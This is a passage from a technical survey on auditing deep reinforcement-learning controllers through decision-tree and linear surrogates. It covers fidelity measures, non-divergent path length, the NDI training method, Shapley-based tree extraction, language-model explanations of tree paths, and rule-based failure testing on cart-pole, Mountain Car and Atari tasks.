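Here $D$ is the set of test states, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* reports 97.9% agreement on 20,000 states held out of training, though its networks are not DQNs.

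The share of test states in which a surrogate chooses the same action as the network is hard to judge without a baseline. If the network pushes right in 80% of the test states, a tree with a single leaf that always outputs "right" scores 80%. The auditor should therefore also report the score of the best constant action.

The result also depends on where the test states come from. Most studies take them from the network's own runs. Engelhardt and colleagues found that a good controller rarely strays from the balance point, so a tree could match the network in nearly all of those states and still choose wrongly whenever the pole leans far over.

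A grid of test states gives every region equal weight. In the first version of the cart-pole study described earlier, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used ten values for each of the four inputs, or 10,000 states. The cart positions covered the whole track and the pole angles went up to the limit of 12 degrees, which is far wider than the range a good controller visits. But both velocities ran only from −0.05 to 0.05. In the standard simulator, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so a real run leaves that range on its first step. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that many of the tested states rarely come up in play, and that this may be why they found no clear relation between how well their soft trees matched the network and how much reward the trees earned on cart-pole.

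### Equal reward from different choices

In the same study, a tree that matched the DQN in roughly 80% of grid states performed about as well as the DQN. This figure probably describes Mountain Car, not cart-pole, because the tree sizes that Dahlin and colleagues give with it belong to their Mountain Car trees. In Mountain Car, the DQN averaged −154.05 over 100 episodes, and ordinary trees of depth 7 or more equalled or slightly beat it. A tree could therefore choose differently from the network in about one grid state in five without measurable loss of reward.

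A tree that differs from the network in some states may still earn a similar average score, either because those states never come up in a run or because the choice makes no difference when they do. An auditor cannot tell which from the average score.

A ceiling on the score makes the problem worse, because every controller that keeps the pole up for the full 200 steps scores 200, however it does so. Dahlin and colleagues' smallest cart-pole tree with a perfect score had three comparisons, and making the trees deeper hardly changed their reward or how often their actions matched the network's.

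Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, warns about another shortcut, comparing written descriptions of two controllers instead of their actions. The preprint covers networks trained with REINFORCE, not DQNs. Liu trained eight networks separately on each of two tasks, divided every input into four bands, and summarised each network as a set of rules of the form "in this cell, take this action". On average, two networks shared 56% of their combined rules. On fresh states, however, they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, a rate that Liu describes as indistinguishable from chance. The study compared separately trained networks rather than a network and its surrogate, but an auditor who judged a surrogate by how familiar its rules looked could be misled in the same way.

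Comparing returns from each starting state gives more detail than comparing averages. Dahlin and colleagues ran the DQN and each tree from the same starting states, 400 for Mountain Car and 625 for cart-pole, and computed the typical difference between the two returns. If a tree earns 20 more than the network from half of the starts and 20 less from the other half, the averages are equal but the typical difference is 20. This measure compares only outcomes, so it can't distinguish two controllers that reach the goal by different routes in the same time. In Mountain Car, the typical difference barely changed with tree depth, and the share of matching actions predicted performance better.

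### Errors in Q-values

For a surrogate that outputs Q-values, an auditor can average the difference between its values and the network's. A small average error does not ensure good choices, as the Mountain Car comparison of Q-value trees showed. An error of 0.02 can reverse the order of two nearly tied actions, while a uniform error of 5 changes no choice. Reversing a near-tie may do little harm, though, because the network's values for the two actions are almost equal.

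Networks with continuous actions need a similar measure because a surrogate's actions almost never match theirs exactly. *ORCAID* (2026) reports the squared difference between the surrogate's actions and the network's, and the ratio of their rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* adds the correlation between the two sets of actions and the share of episodes in which the surrogate tree keeps its balance for 1,000 steps. The correlation is not enough without the error, because a tree that always pushed half as hard as the network would still have a perfect correlation.

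### Non-divergent path length

None of these measures accounts for when in a run the mismatches happen. The timing matters because once their actions differ, the tree and the network end up in different states.

Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, define a measure that depends on it. Let $\tau$ be a run of the network, with states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ The NPL of a surrogate $\hat\pi$ on this run is

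$$L(\hat\pi \mid \tau) = \max\{\,t : \hat\pi(s_n) = a_n \text{ for every } n \leq t\,\}$$

and it is 0 if the very first actions differ. If the surrogate agrees at steps 1 and 2 but not at step 3, the NPL is 2. It may agree again in the states the network visits at steps 4 and 5, but these matches don't count, because the surrogate's own choice at step 3 could have taken it somewhere else.

In a 500-step run of cart-pole, one tree might disagree with the network only at step 1. It would match the network in 99.8% of the states but have an NPL of 0. A second tree might disagree only at the last 50 steps. It would match in just 90% of the states but have an NPL of 450. The second tree is a much better copy for an auditor who wants to prove something about the first 40 steps.

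The number of matches in a run is at least the NPL, since every step before the first mismatch is a match. A high share of matching actions is therefore necessary for a long NPL but doesn't guarantee one.

### Why it doesn't matter who drives

The share of matching actions can depend on whether the auditor uses the network's runs or the surrogate's. Suppose a tree first disagrees with the network at step 100. In the network's run, the network makes the right push, the pole stays up, and the tree agrees at every other step, which gives 499 matches out of 500. In the tree's run, the wrong push at step 100 tips the pole. The tree then chooses wrongly at every step until the pole falls at step 110, which gives 99 matches out of 110, or 90%. The NPL is 99 in both cases.

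Abdelzad and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any two deterministic controllers $\pi$ and $\pi'$, even when the environment is random:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\pi \mid \tau^{\pi'})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\pi' \mid \tau^{\pi})\right]$$

On the left, $\pi'$ generates the runs and $\pi$ is compared with it, and on the right the roles are swapped.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. The start state has the same distribution whichever controller is running, so the chance that the two agree on the first action is the same in both cases. If they have agreed for $t$ steps, both would have taken the same actions so far, so the next state has the same distribution under either controller, and so does the chance that they agree at step $t+1$. For every $t$, the chance of agreeing for at least $t$ steps is therefore the same under either controller. The expected NPL is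 the sum of these chances, so it is also the same, as is the whole distribution of NPLs, which these chances determine.

The theorem is useful to an auditor with limited access. An auditor with only logs of the network can feed the logged states to the tree in order and note the first mismatch, without running the environment. One with a simulator can run the tree and query the network. Both methods estimate the same quantity, as long as the logs begin at the start of an episode and the start states follow the same distribution.

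### How a small error rate shortens the common path

Suppose a tree disagrees with the network in 3% of states, and the disagreements are independent from one step to the next. The chance that a run has not diverged after $t$ steps is $0.97^t$. After 50 steps, about 22% of runs are still on the network's path. The expected NPL in a very long run is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32 steps.

For 95% of runs to still match the network's after 50 steps, the tree could disagree with the network in only about 0.1% of states. Over a full 500-step episode, the limit would be about 0.01%. Even with the 97.9% agreement reported for the multi-agent trees, only about 35% of runs would still match after 50 steps, counting a single agent.

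Real disagreements tend to cluster in particular regions of the state space, so they are not independent. An average disagreement rate of 3% over 50 steps gives an average of 1.5 disagreements per run. These could all fall in the 3% of runs that go wrong at every step, leaving 97% that never diverge, or they could be spread one or two to a run, so that every run diverges within 50 steps. The calculation shows why a high share of matches doesn't guarantee that whole runs will match, but the actual NPL has to be measured directly.

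### DAgger and VIPER in the first steps

In their first test, Abdelzad and colleagues trained trees to imitate a cart-pole DQN by plain behavioural cloning, DAgger and VIPER, using the same total amount of data for each method. They measured how often each tree disagreed with the DQN up to a given step. DAgger and VIPER had much higher error rates than cloning, with marked peaks before step 20. A version of cloning that used only the first 40 steps of each run did best. They averaged the results over ten trees per method and estimated the errors from 10,000 rollouts.

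This is probably because both methods add states that the copy reaches by mistake. A tree of limited size must use some of its splits on those states, which leaves fewer for the states that the network visits. VIPER also gives little weight to near-ties, which are common at the start of a cart-pole run, so some of the early disagreements may have had no effect on balancing. These trees followed the network's path poorly at the start, but the test does not establish that they balanced the pole poorly. It is also a single small experiment on one task.

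### Training only up to the first disagreement

The team's own method, Non-Divergent Imitation (NDI), looks for the tree with the highest expected NPL. The difficulty is that the useful part of each run ends where the tree first disagrees with the network, and this point is unknown until the tree exists. NDI gets round this by using the tree from the previous round to estimate it:

1. Draw 25 new start states and record the network's action in each.
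2. Go through every stored run from its start and compare the network's actions with those of the previous tree.
3. Cut the run just after the first disagreement. If the stored part ends before there is one, let the network continue until a disagreement occurs or the episode ends.
4. Train a new tree on all the states in these shortened runs, and return to step 1.

The first round has no previous tree, so the network takes its place. Comparing the network with itself produces no disagreements, so the first tree learns from complete runs.

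The state with the disagreement stays in the training data, labelled with the network's action. If the previous tree disagreed with the network at step 12, the next one trains on steps 1 to 12 and may match the network at step 12, which would let the run continue further. When Abdelzad and colleagues left this extra state out, the trees had a much lower NPL, they suspect because the training data grew too slowly. They have not proved that the procedure converges on the best tree, but they argue that any tree it converges on should be close to the best if its NPL is long.

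After 40 rounds, the program selects one tree by elimination. It estimates each tree's expected NPL from a set of rollouts, discards the worse half, doubles the number of rollouts per tree, and repeats until one tree is left. NDI treats the network as a black box, using only its chosen actions, but it requires an environment in which the network can continue a run.

### Results on three Q-networks

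Abdelzad and colleagues tested NDI on DQNs for Mountain Car, cart-pole and Atari Pong, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They limited the trees to a depth of 5 for Mountain Car and 12 for the other two. As a baseline, they trained trees by cloning on the same number of states, taken in order from complete runs. They estimated each tree's expected NPL from 10,000 rollouts, or 20,000 for Pong.

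In Mountain Car, NDI's trees had a higher NPL than the cloned trees, and the lead widened with every round. The cloned trees got worse by this measure as they received more data, even though they kept growing. This is probably because the additional states came from all parts of the run, so the tree used its few splits on later steps at the expense of the early ones.

The advantage was smaller in cart-pole, where cloning also improved with more data. Abdelzad and colleagues connect this to how cart-pole runs spread apart near their starting states. Among trees of equal size, NDI's still had the higher NPL.

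The difference was largest in Pong. The NPL of the cloned trees fell to nearly zero, while that of NDI's trees was still rising after 40 rounds. Cloning did best in round 2, when it had trained on about 133 states from the beginning of a single run, out of about 1,600 in a complete run. Adding the rest of the game made the cloned trees much larger and much less faithful from the first step, mainly because of a problem with Pong's features, which the next part explains.

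The 50 repetitions compare NDI only with cloning, so the evidence favouring NDI over DAgger and VIPER comes from the smaller cart-pole test. The team also judged the trees by NPL, size and use of data, not by reward. A tree trained only on the opening of each run may do badly later, so NDI's trees are suited to analysing early steps but not obviously to playing the game.

### What NPL leaves out

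Under NPL, any disagreement over an action ends the common path. In Atari Pong, this happens when the tree chooses "up" and the network chooses "up with fire", even if the paddle moves in exactly the same way. Before measuring, an auditor can merge actions that have identical effects. Near-ties are harder to handle because the actions have different effects. Two different pushes on an upright pole may be equally good, but they lead to different states, so the runs separate. If the auditor ignored such a disagreement and kept counting, the result would no longer be the length of a shared path.

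Very different patterns of divergence can also produce the same average NPL. If half the runs diverge immediately and the other half match for all 500 steps, the average is 250, though no run diverges near step 250. The share of runs still undiverged after 10, 50 or 200 steps is more informative. NPL also cannot exceed the length of the run, so a perfect copy of a controller that drops the pole after 30 steps has an NPL of 30.

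NPL applies only to the start states used in the measurement. Cart-pole's usual start states all have the pole close to upright, so a long NPL from them is no evidence about a run that begins with the pole at 10 degrees.

### When two states look the same to the tree

Some disagreements are unavoidable because the tree sees less than the network. The hand-made features for Atari Pong, which can be identical for two different screens, put a ceiling on the share of matching actions. Suppose 100 recorded screens have identical features, and the network goes up on 70 of them and down on 30. The best a tree can do is always go up and match 70. If $z$ stands for a particular list of features and $a$ for the network's action, the highest possible share over all states is

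$$\sum_z P(z)\, \max_a P(a \mid z)$$

If the ceiling on agreement were 96%, even a tree of unlimited size would match the network for all 50 steps in only about 13% of runs, again assuming that steps are independent. An auditor can estimate the ceiling by grouping recorded states with identical features, if exact repeats are common.

These conflicts explain the Pong results. A complete run contains many of them, and cloning trained the surrogate on all of them. NDI's training runs stopped at the first disagreement, so they contained far fewer. Abdelzad and colleagues note that a tree can play well despite the lost information. Bastani and colleagues' trees used the same features and reached the maximum score of 21.

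Features can also raise fidelity if they contain information the tree would otherwise lack. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trees given only the 14 raw numbers from each agent's sensors matched the networks in 78.2% of states, while trees given 50 designed features matched them in 97.9%. The networks also received messages from teammates, which the raw numbers left out. Twenty of the designed features described those messages, so part of the improvement probably came from giving the trees information they had lacked.

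### Tree size and fidelity

A tree with all the right inputs may still be too small, because an ordinary tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with steps. Many control rules have such boundaries. *CDT* (2020), a study of cascading decision trees, gives a simple one for cart-pole, with $\theta$ for the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ for its angular velocity: push right if

$$3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$$

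and otherwise push left.

For example, suppose the network chooses one action above the diagonal of a unit square and the other below it. The tree cuts the square into $k$ vertical strips of equal width, then cuts each strip once horizontally, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The result is a staircase that approximates the diagonal with $2k$ leaves.

In each strip, the tree is wrong in two small triangles between the step and the diagonal. Each triangle is $1/(2k)$ wide and $1/(2k)$ high, so its area is $1/(8k^2)$. The two together have an area of $1/(4k^2)$, and the total over all $k$ strips is

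$$k \times \frac{1}{4k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}$$

An error of 1% therefore requires 25 strips and 50 leaves, and each halving of the error doubles the size of the tree:

| Leaves | Area of disagreement | Runs undiverged after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1% | 20% |
| 50 | 1% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 95% |

The last column is calculated as if the states of a run were independent and spread evenly over the square, but in practice they are neither. The cart-pole rule pushes the pole back towards the diagonal from both sides, so a run spends much of its time close to the boundary, where the tree's errors are. The NPL would therefore be shorter than in the table, though many of those errors would reduce the return only slightly because the two actions have similar values there.

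A tree that splits on one input at a time needs even more leaves when a sloping boundary depends on more inputs. If the boundary depends on all four of cart-pole's inputs, the tree has to divide three of them into bands to follow the fourth, and halving the error takes about eight times as many leaves. An oblique tree reproduces any single straight boundary exactly with two leaves, but its rule is harder to read.

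An auditor who finds low fidelity should identify the cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. If the tree matches the network well on its training states but poorly on new ones, it needs more training data. If it matches poorly even on the training states but improves as it grows, it is too small. If the network outputs different actions for states with identical features, only better features will help.

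### Critiques of fidelity scores from other kinds of model

Recent work on other models also raises doubt about whether a high score covers the part of the network's behaviour that matters. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict a number, such as a person's medical insurance cost. Eshbaugh trained a linear formula to copy such a network and measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than guessing the average. The copy fitted the network's outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the copy 0.67, while a linear formula trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. The copy reproduced most of the network's output but missed what made the network more accurate than a linear formula.

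An auditor wants to know what the network does, so the copy's poor predictions of the truth are not in themselves a fault. However, the missing 8% was not a random sample of the network's behaviour. In a controller, a small share of mismatches could likewise contain most of the choices that decide whether a run succeeds.

Eshbaugh's test on California house prices also shows that fidelity can vary with the inputs. He trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes. The copy's fit was about 0.65 there and in the highest-income areas, but only 0.29 in the lowest. A score from ordinary conditions may therefore not hold in unusual ones, such as states that a controller never reaches in normal runs.

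Two models can also agree on the answer while relying on different inputs. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's ($r^2$ of 0.718), but its responses to the deletions accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's responses (0.451).

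Part of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the $r^2$ was 0.66 over all questions, but it fell to 0.42 and 0.35 when Chlenski and colleagues grouped the questions by correct answer. Among questions that both models of a pair answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement could reverse. The figures don't transfer to trees and DQNs, because these models were trained separately, whereas a surrogate learns from the network it copies. But being right about the same things can still inflate the share of matching actions. When the ball in Pong is far above the paddle, any competent controller moves up, so a tree that had learned nothing specific about this network would score high on a test set full of such states.

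## Reading and testing the network through its surrogate

Even without proving anything, an auditor who knows how closely a surrogate follows the network can read it for clues about why the network acts as it does and use it to decide where to look for failures. Any finding has been shown only for the surrogate until someone checks it on the network.

### A small cart-pole tree, rule by rule

Suppose an auditor copies a cart-pole DQN and gets a tree with three comparisons and four leaves:

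1. If the pole is turning right faster than 0.2 radians per second, push right.
2. If it is turning left faster than 0.2 radians per second, push left.
3. If it is turning more slowly and leans right, push right.
4. If it is turning more slowly and leans left, push left.

The first two rules suggest that the network reacts to the pole's motion before its lean. But rule 1 also covers a pole that leans 10 degrees left while swinging back to the right. A right push there would stop the swing and let the pole fall. A good controller rarely reaches such states, so the tree may have learned the rule from states where the pole was both swinging and leaning right. The auditor can give the network this exact state, and if the network pushes left, rule 1 is too broad.

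The boundary between rules 3 and 4 is at exactly upright, where near-ties between actions are common, so the auditor should compare the action gaps on either side before trying to explain it.

The tree has no splits on the cart's position or velocity. The network's output may not depend on them, the tree may have run out of splits, or the cart may have stayed so close to the centre that position made no difference in the recorded runs. The auditor can test whether the network uses position by moving the cart two units to the right in each of 1,000 recorded states and counting how often the network's chosen action changes. If it changes in 300 of them, the tree has left out a variable that the network uses.

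The number of training states behind each rule also matters. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports that number at every leaf of its trees, along with the share of those states in which the network took the leaf's action. One leaf in a tree for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man holds 76,141 states, and the network took the leaf's action in 99.7% of them. A rule based on 40 states deserves much less confidence, even if it seems more plausible.

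To explain a single puzzling choice, an auditor can instead fit a local tree. The auditor makes many small random changes to the state where it occurred, records the network's action in each changed state, and trains a tree on the results. Two or three rules may be enough because the tree covers only a small region. The rules apply only in that region, and a wider range of changes can produce different ones.

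### A formula copied from a cart-pole DQN

Qian and colleagues also copied a real cart-pole DQN, using a linear formula instead of a tree. With $x$ for the cart's position and $\theta$ for the pole's angle in radians, and dots for their rates of change, it is

$$f = 0.594 + 1.48\,x + 1.26\,\dot{x} + 3.97\,\theta + 2.62\,\dot\theta$$

In their other tasks, they round the result to the nearest action number. In cart-pole, 0 is left and 1 is right, so an $f$ above 0.5 would mean a push to the right.

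The positive weight on $x$ helps bring the cart back to the centre, even though it favours pushing right when the cart is already too far right. A right push tips the pole left, and the left pushes that then catch the pole carry the cart back. An auditor who didn't know this might report the weight as a fault.

Other parts of the formula are harder to defend. With the cart centred and everything at rest, it selects a push to the right even if the pole leans up to 1.4 degrees left. This could reflect a real bias in the network, or it could come from near-ties and an imperfect fit. With the cart one unit right of centre and the pole leaning 10 degrees left, both at rest, $f$ is 0.594 + 1.48 − 0.69, or about 1.38, so the formula again selects a push to the right, which would make the pole fall further. A single query to the network in that state would show the auditor whether the formula is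 wrong there or the network makes the same dangerous choice.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Inputs that nearly always change together cause a harder problem, because a controller can rely on one while appearing to use the other. Delfosse and colleagues describe the best-known case, from Atari Pong, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024).

Networks trained on Pong from pixels get nearly perfect scores, and their paddles move with the ball. Saliency maps highlight the ball and the paddles, which fits the obvious explanation that the network tracks the ball and moves its paddle to meet it.

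Delfosse and colleagues built a different kind of controller, whose intermediate steps a person can inspect. It first lists the objects on the screen and their positions, then computes relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to a paddle. It chooses its action from those quantities alone, and the researchers turned this last step into readable rules. The rules for Pong relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's height is a good substitute for the ball's.

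The readable rules showed this only for the controller they came from. The pixel networks were trained separately, so for them this was only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by hiding the opponent, which should not affect a player who watches the ball. The pixel networks then failed to return the ball.

Hiding a paddle also creates a screen that the network has never seen, and the network might fail for that reason alone. The altered-game tests remove much of this objection, because the networks also lost heavily to an opponent whose paddle was motionless but still on the screen. Together, the two results are good evidence that these networks depended on the opponent's movement. The networks were trained with PPO, so the results don't establish that a DQN learns the same shortcut.

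The readable design also let the researchers repair the controller. They removed the opponent from the list of objects it could use and retrained it, so it had to rely on the ball.

An auditor who copies a Pong DQN into a decision tree could still miss that the network follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. If the two are at nearly the same height in almost every recorded state, splitting on either one separates the actions about equally well. CART picks whichever split fits slightly better, so the network may be relying on the paddle even if the tree mentions only the ball. Recording extra states from a game with a motionless opponent separates the two inputs, and a tree trained on those states shows which one predicts the network's choices.

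### SILVER and ReShap: trees over unnamed features

The inputs have names in both cart-pole and the Pong case. Two related methods try to produce readable copies of networks that see only pixels. Both build on SILVER, which Peilang Li, Umer Siddique and Yongcan Cao introduced in 2025 for tasks with two actions and a few named inputs.

SILVER uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a result among the inputs that produced it. For input $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value is

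$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $v(C)$ is the network's average output over states that share the known values of the inputs in $C$. Suppose a cart-pole controller outputs −1 for left and 1 for right. Its average output is 0 when nothing is known about the state, 0.6 when only the angle is known, 0.8 when only the angular velocity is known, and 1 when both are. The angle adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The angular velocity gets 0.6, and the two values add up to the full output of 1.

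Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER to Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees a coyote. Their method works as follows:

1. Reduce each screen to 16 numbers, using the convolutional layers of a network.
2. Compute the Shapley values of those numbers for states from 1,000 episodes.
3. Sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions, by the similarity of their Shapley values.
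4. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to the midpoint between them.
5. Ask the network for its action in each of these boundary states, and fit a tree or formula to the answers.

The fifth step is new. The original SILVER inferred a boundary state's action from its position between clusters, which becomes ambiguous when many clusters are close together. Step 4 leaves very little training data because it produces only one boundary state for each pair of actions. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions give 36 boundary states, and Road Runner's 18 give 153.

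The tree copied from the Road Runner DQN earned slightly more reward than the network, but it chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. Its rules are therefore an unreliable explanation of the network's behavior, since they lead to a different action in nearly half the states.

*ReShap*, from a partly overlapping team, drops the clustering and trains on every state the network visits. Shapley values now serve only to describe which features matter. Qian and colleagues report the reward of each copy as a percentage of the DQN's:

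| Game | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471% |

Linear regression does badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. If a state resembles some in which the network chose action 2 and others in which it chose action 8, the regression may output 5, which can be an unrelated action. Logistic regression gives each action its own score and picks the action with the highest score.

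In Lunar Lander, the tree matched the DQN in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the DQN's reward. The logistic formula matched the DQN in only 73.0% of states but earned almost twice as much as the tree. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. An auditor needs to put fidelity first, and neither copy is very faithful to the DQN.

In both Atari games, the A2C network took the same action at every step of the recorded runs, so a tree with a single leaf matches it perfectly. This match is not evidence for or against the method, but the single leaf shows that the network's actions did not change with what was on the screen.

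### Reading rules whose inputs have no meaning

The 16 numbers that *ReShap* extracts from a screen have no names. In one worked example for Ms. Pac-Man, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and arrives at action 7. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn such paths into prose. The resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. This describes the path accurately but doesn't explain the action in terms of ghosts, pellets or walls.

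The trees for Lunar Lander are easier to read because the eight inputs are physical quantities, such as height, speed and tilt. Even so, different methods can give different results about how much an input matters. By Shapley value, vertical speed was the most influential input for all three networks, including the DQN. But in the linear formula copied from the DQN, vertical speed has a weight of only −0.03, compared with −2.69 in the formula copied from the PPO network. The linear copy of the DQN scored very poorly, so its weights are probably a worse guide than the Shapley values.

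Qian and colleagues cut the printed trees to a depth of three to keep them legible, but the fidelity and reward figures come from the full trees. An auditor who studies a printed tree can't assume that those figures apply to it.

Both papers include a user study, the first with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning and the second with 50 participants. Participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree copied from a PPO network, and worked out which action the tree would choose. After four questions, they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers also recorded accuracy and response time, and both teams conclude that people could understand and trust the trees.

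The design supports a narrower conclusion because the later study scored answers against the tree, so a participant could answer correctly without knowing what any feature represents or what the network would do. For example, one question gives feature 12 as 6,893, feature 4 as 765 and feature 2 as 6,188. These are all below the thresholds in the earlier paper's tree (14,173, 2,305 and 6,695), so the answer is action 7. The later paper's own tree starts with feature 13, which its questions leave out, so the 50 participants seem to have read the earlier tree, which came from 36 boundary states.

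In a stronger test, people would predict the network's action, including in states where the tree and the network disagree. Someone who had learned only to follow the tree would get exactly those states wrong.

### Explanations in plain language

Even a tree with named inputs can be too large to read, but the path to any one decision is short. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use that path to explain decisions in ordinary language. They use DAgger to train a tree to imitate a controller, extract the comparisons that lead to the tree's action in a given state, and give these to a language model with a description of the task and some examples. The method needs only states and actions, so it could work on a DQN with named inputs.

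Their main tests used hand-written controllers so that the researchers would know the real reason for every action. In a simulated rescue task, a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms containing rubble and victims. They either clear rubble and help victims as soon as they find them, or explore every room first. An engineer moving east could be following either strategy, but if the tree's path contains only checks for unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring.

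The team compared giving GPT-4 tree paths with giving it sample states and actions, or no information about behaviour. A human expert graded the explanations, 20 for each condition. When the engineer and medic were exploring but their move fitted both strategies, explanations based on tree paths identified the strategy in 90% of cases. The other two methods never identified it, because GPT-4 defaulted to the explanation that anyone in a rescue task would rescue first. When the agents ignored both victims and rubble and walked a fixed route, explanations based on tree paths identified the strategy in 80% of cases, compared with 5% and 0% for the other methods.

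The explanations were much less reliable about details. In the same ambiguous cases, they named the right destination only 35% of the time. They contained far fewer false statements than the alternatives, though some remained. Giving GPT-4 sample states and actions sometimes led to more false statements than giving it no information, apparently because it answered more cautiously when it had less information. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now old, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

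A correct prediction of the next move can also be based on a wrong explanation. For the fixed route, GPT-4 given samples predicted the next move in roughly six cases out of ten because the agent mostly went north and south, but it never identified why the agent moved that way.

*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of this work, also let users ask follow-up questions, such as what the agent would do if a room contained rubble. Participants found this helpful. But a single path through the tree contains only the comparisons for one state, and the changed state may follow another branch. In that case, the language model's answer is a guess. Running the changed state through the tree and the network gives an actual answer.

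### Unearned trust

People may trust a network more after reading a clear account of its surrogate, even if the account is wrong. The user study by Zhang and colleagues supports this objection. They asked 29 participants to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Participants predicted significantly more accurately with explanations based on tree paths, and about as accurately as with a human expert's explanations.

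The same participants could not spot false statements. The researchers asked them to mark anything incorrect or illogical, and their marks had no significant relation to the actual errors. Participants also did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on sample states and actions, even though the latter had often misidentified the strategy in the earlier tests. In interviews, some noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's behaviour but liked it anyway because it could have been true of another agent. The sample was small and consisted of university students, so professional auditors might do better.

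False statements did not significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions either. A helpful explanation may therefore contain errors that neither its reader nor a test of its usefulness detects. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe the agent's actual decision process, but argue that the explanations only need to be accurate enough for their purpose, like the rough mental models people use to predict their pets. That standard is reasonable for someone working alongside a robot, but too weak for an auditor signing off on a safety claim.

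The best way for an auditor to check each explanation is to test what it predicts about the network, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounds.

Researchers do not always test readability on people. *ORCAID* used six language models as judges, and they mostly rated its rules as more interpretable than ordinary trees. The paper leaves to future work whether human readers agree with these ratings.

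### Mirrored rules as tests

A tester can also use a surrogate's rules to look for failures. Cart-pole is symmetrical, so a controller that handles a fall to the right should handle a fall to the left. Suppose the surrogate contains the rule "if the pole leans more than 3 degrees right and is turning right, push right". Its mirror image is "if the pole leans more than 3 degrees left and is turning left, push left". The tester can let the network control the cart but force a left push whenever the mirrored rule applies. If the average reward rises, the network was handling falls to the left worse than it could.

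*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) introduced this approach as LEGIBLE. It learns rules from a controller's most important decisions, extends them to related situations through symmetries and similar relations, and then forces the controller to follow them. The method found weaknesses in every controller tested, across six Pac-Man and five driving environments. Following the extended rules raised average reward by up to 273%.

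*ORCAID* adapts the idea to continuous actions. Its controllers were trained with DDPG, in which a network directly outputs an action such as an amount of force, so the results are evidence about the method and not about DQNs. For each surrogate, the researchers tried 50 randomly chosen transformations for each of four ways of mirroring. With ORCAID's rules, 38% of the attempts on a task with two linked pendulums improved on the original controller, by 5.0% at best, but no attempts did on a task with a robot arm reaching for a target.

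Gains of a few percent should be treated with caution. Scores vary from run to run, so a tester who tries 200 overrides and keeps the best will probably see some improvement by luck. Rerunning the network from fresh start states, with and without that override, removes most of this effect. An asymmetry is not necessarily a fault either, since it may come from near-ties between action values.

*DreamTest* (2026) uses a surrogate of the environment rather than of the controller. It ranks likely failures with this learned model, then checks them in the simulator. The check is essential because the model may be wrong about how the pole or the ball moves and so predict failures that would never happen.

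### What a search can establish

A failure found through a surrogate is confirmed once the tester reproduces it with the network in control. Suppose the tree drops the pole from a certain start state, and the tester then runs the DQN from the same state. If the pole falls again, that run is direct evidence about the DQN, even if the tree is a poor copy everywhere else. Anyone with the network and the simulator can repeat the run. It doesn't show whether the simulator is realistic or whether the start state could occur in use.

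If the DQN keeps the pole up, the failure was specific to the tree. The run is still useful because it contains a state in which the two controllers chose different actions, and the auditor can add that state to the training data.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tree matches the network in 98% of states, and the network makes a dangerous choice in 0.5% of states. All of those dangerous choices could lie in the 2% where the tree behaves differently, so a search guided by the tree might never go near them. The search method also limits which faults can be found. If a network pushes the wrong way whether the fall is to the right or the left, its behaviour is symmetrical, and mirroring the rules copied from it would only force the same wrong pushes.

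## Proving properties of the surrogate, and running it in the network's place

A search that finds no failures doesn't show that none exist. For a decision tree, an auditor can sometimes settle the question with a proof, because a tree divides up its inputs much more simply than a network does. The proof covers only the tree, so the simplest way to make it apply to the system is to let the tree control the system.

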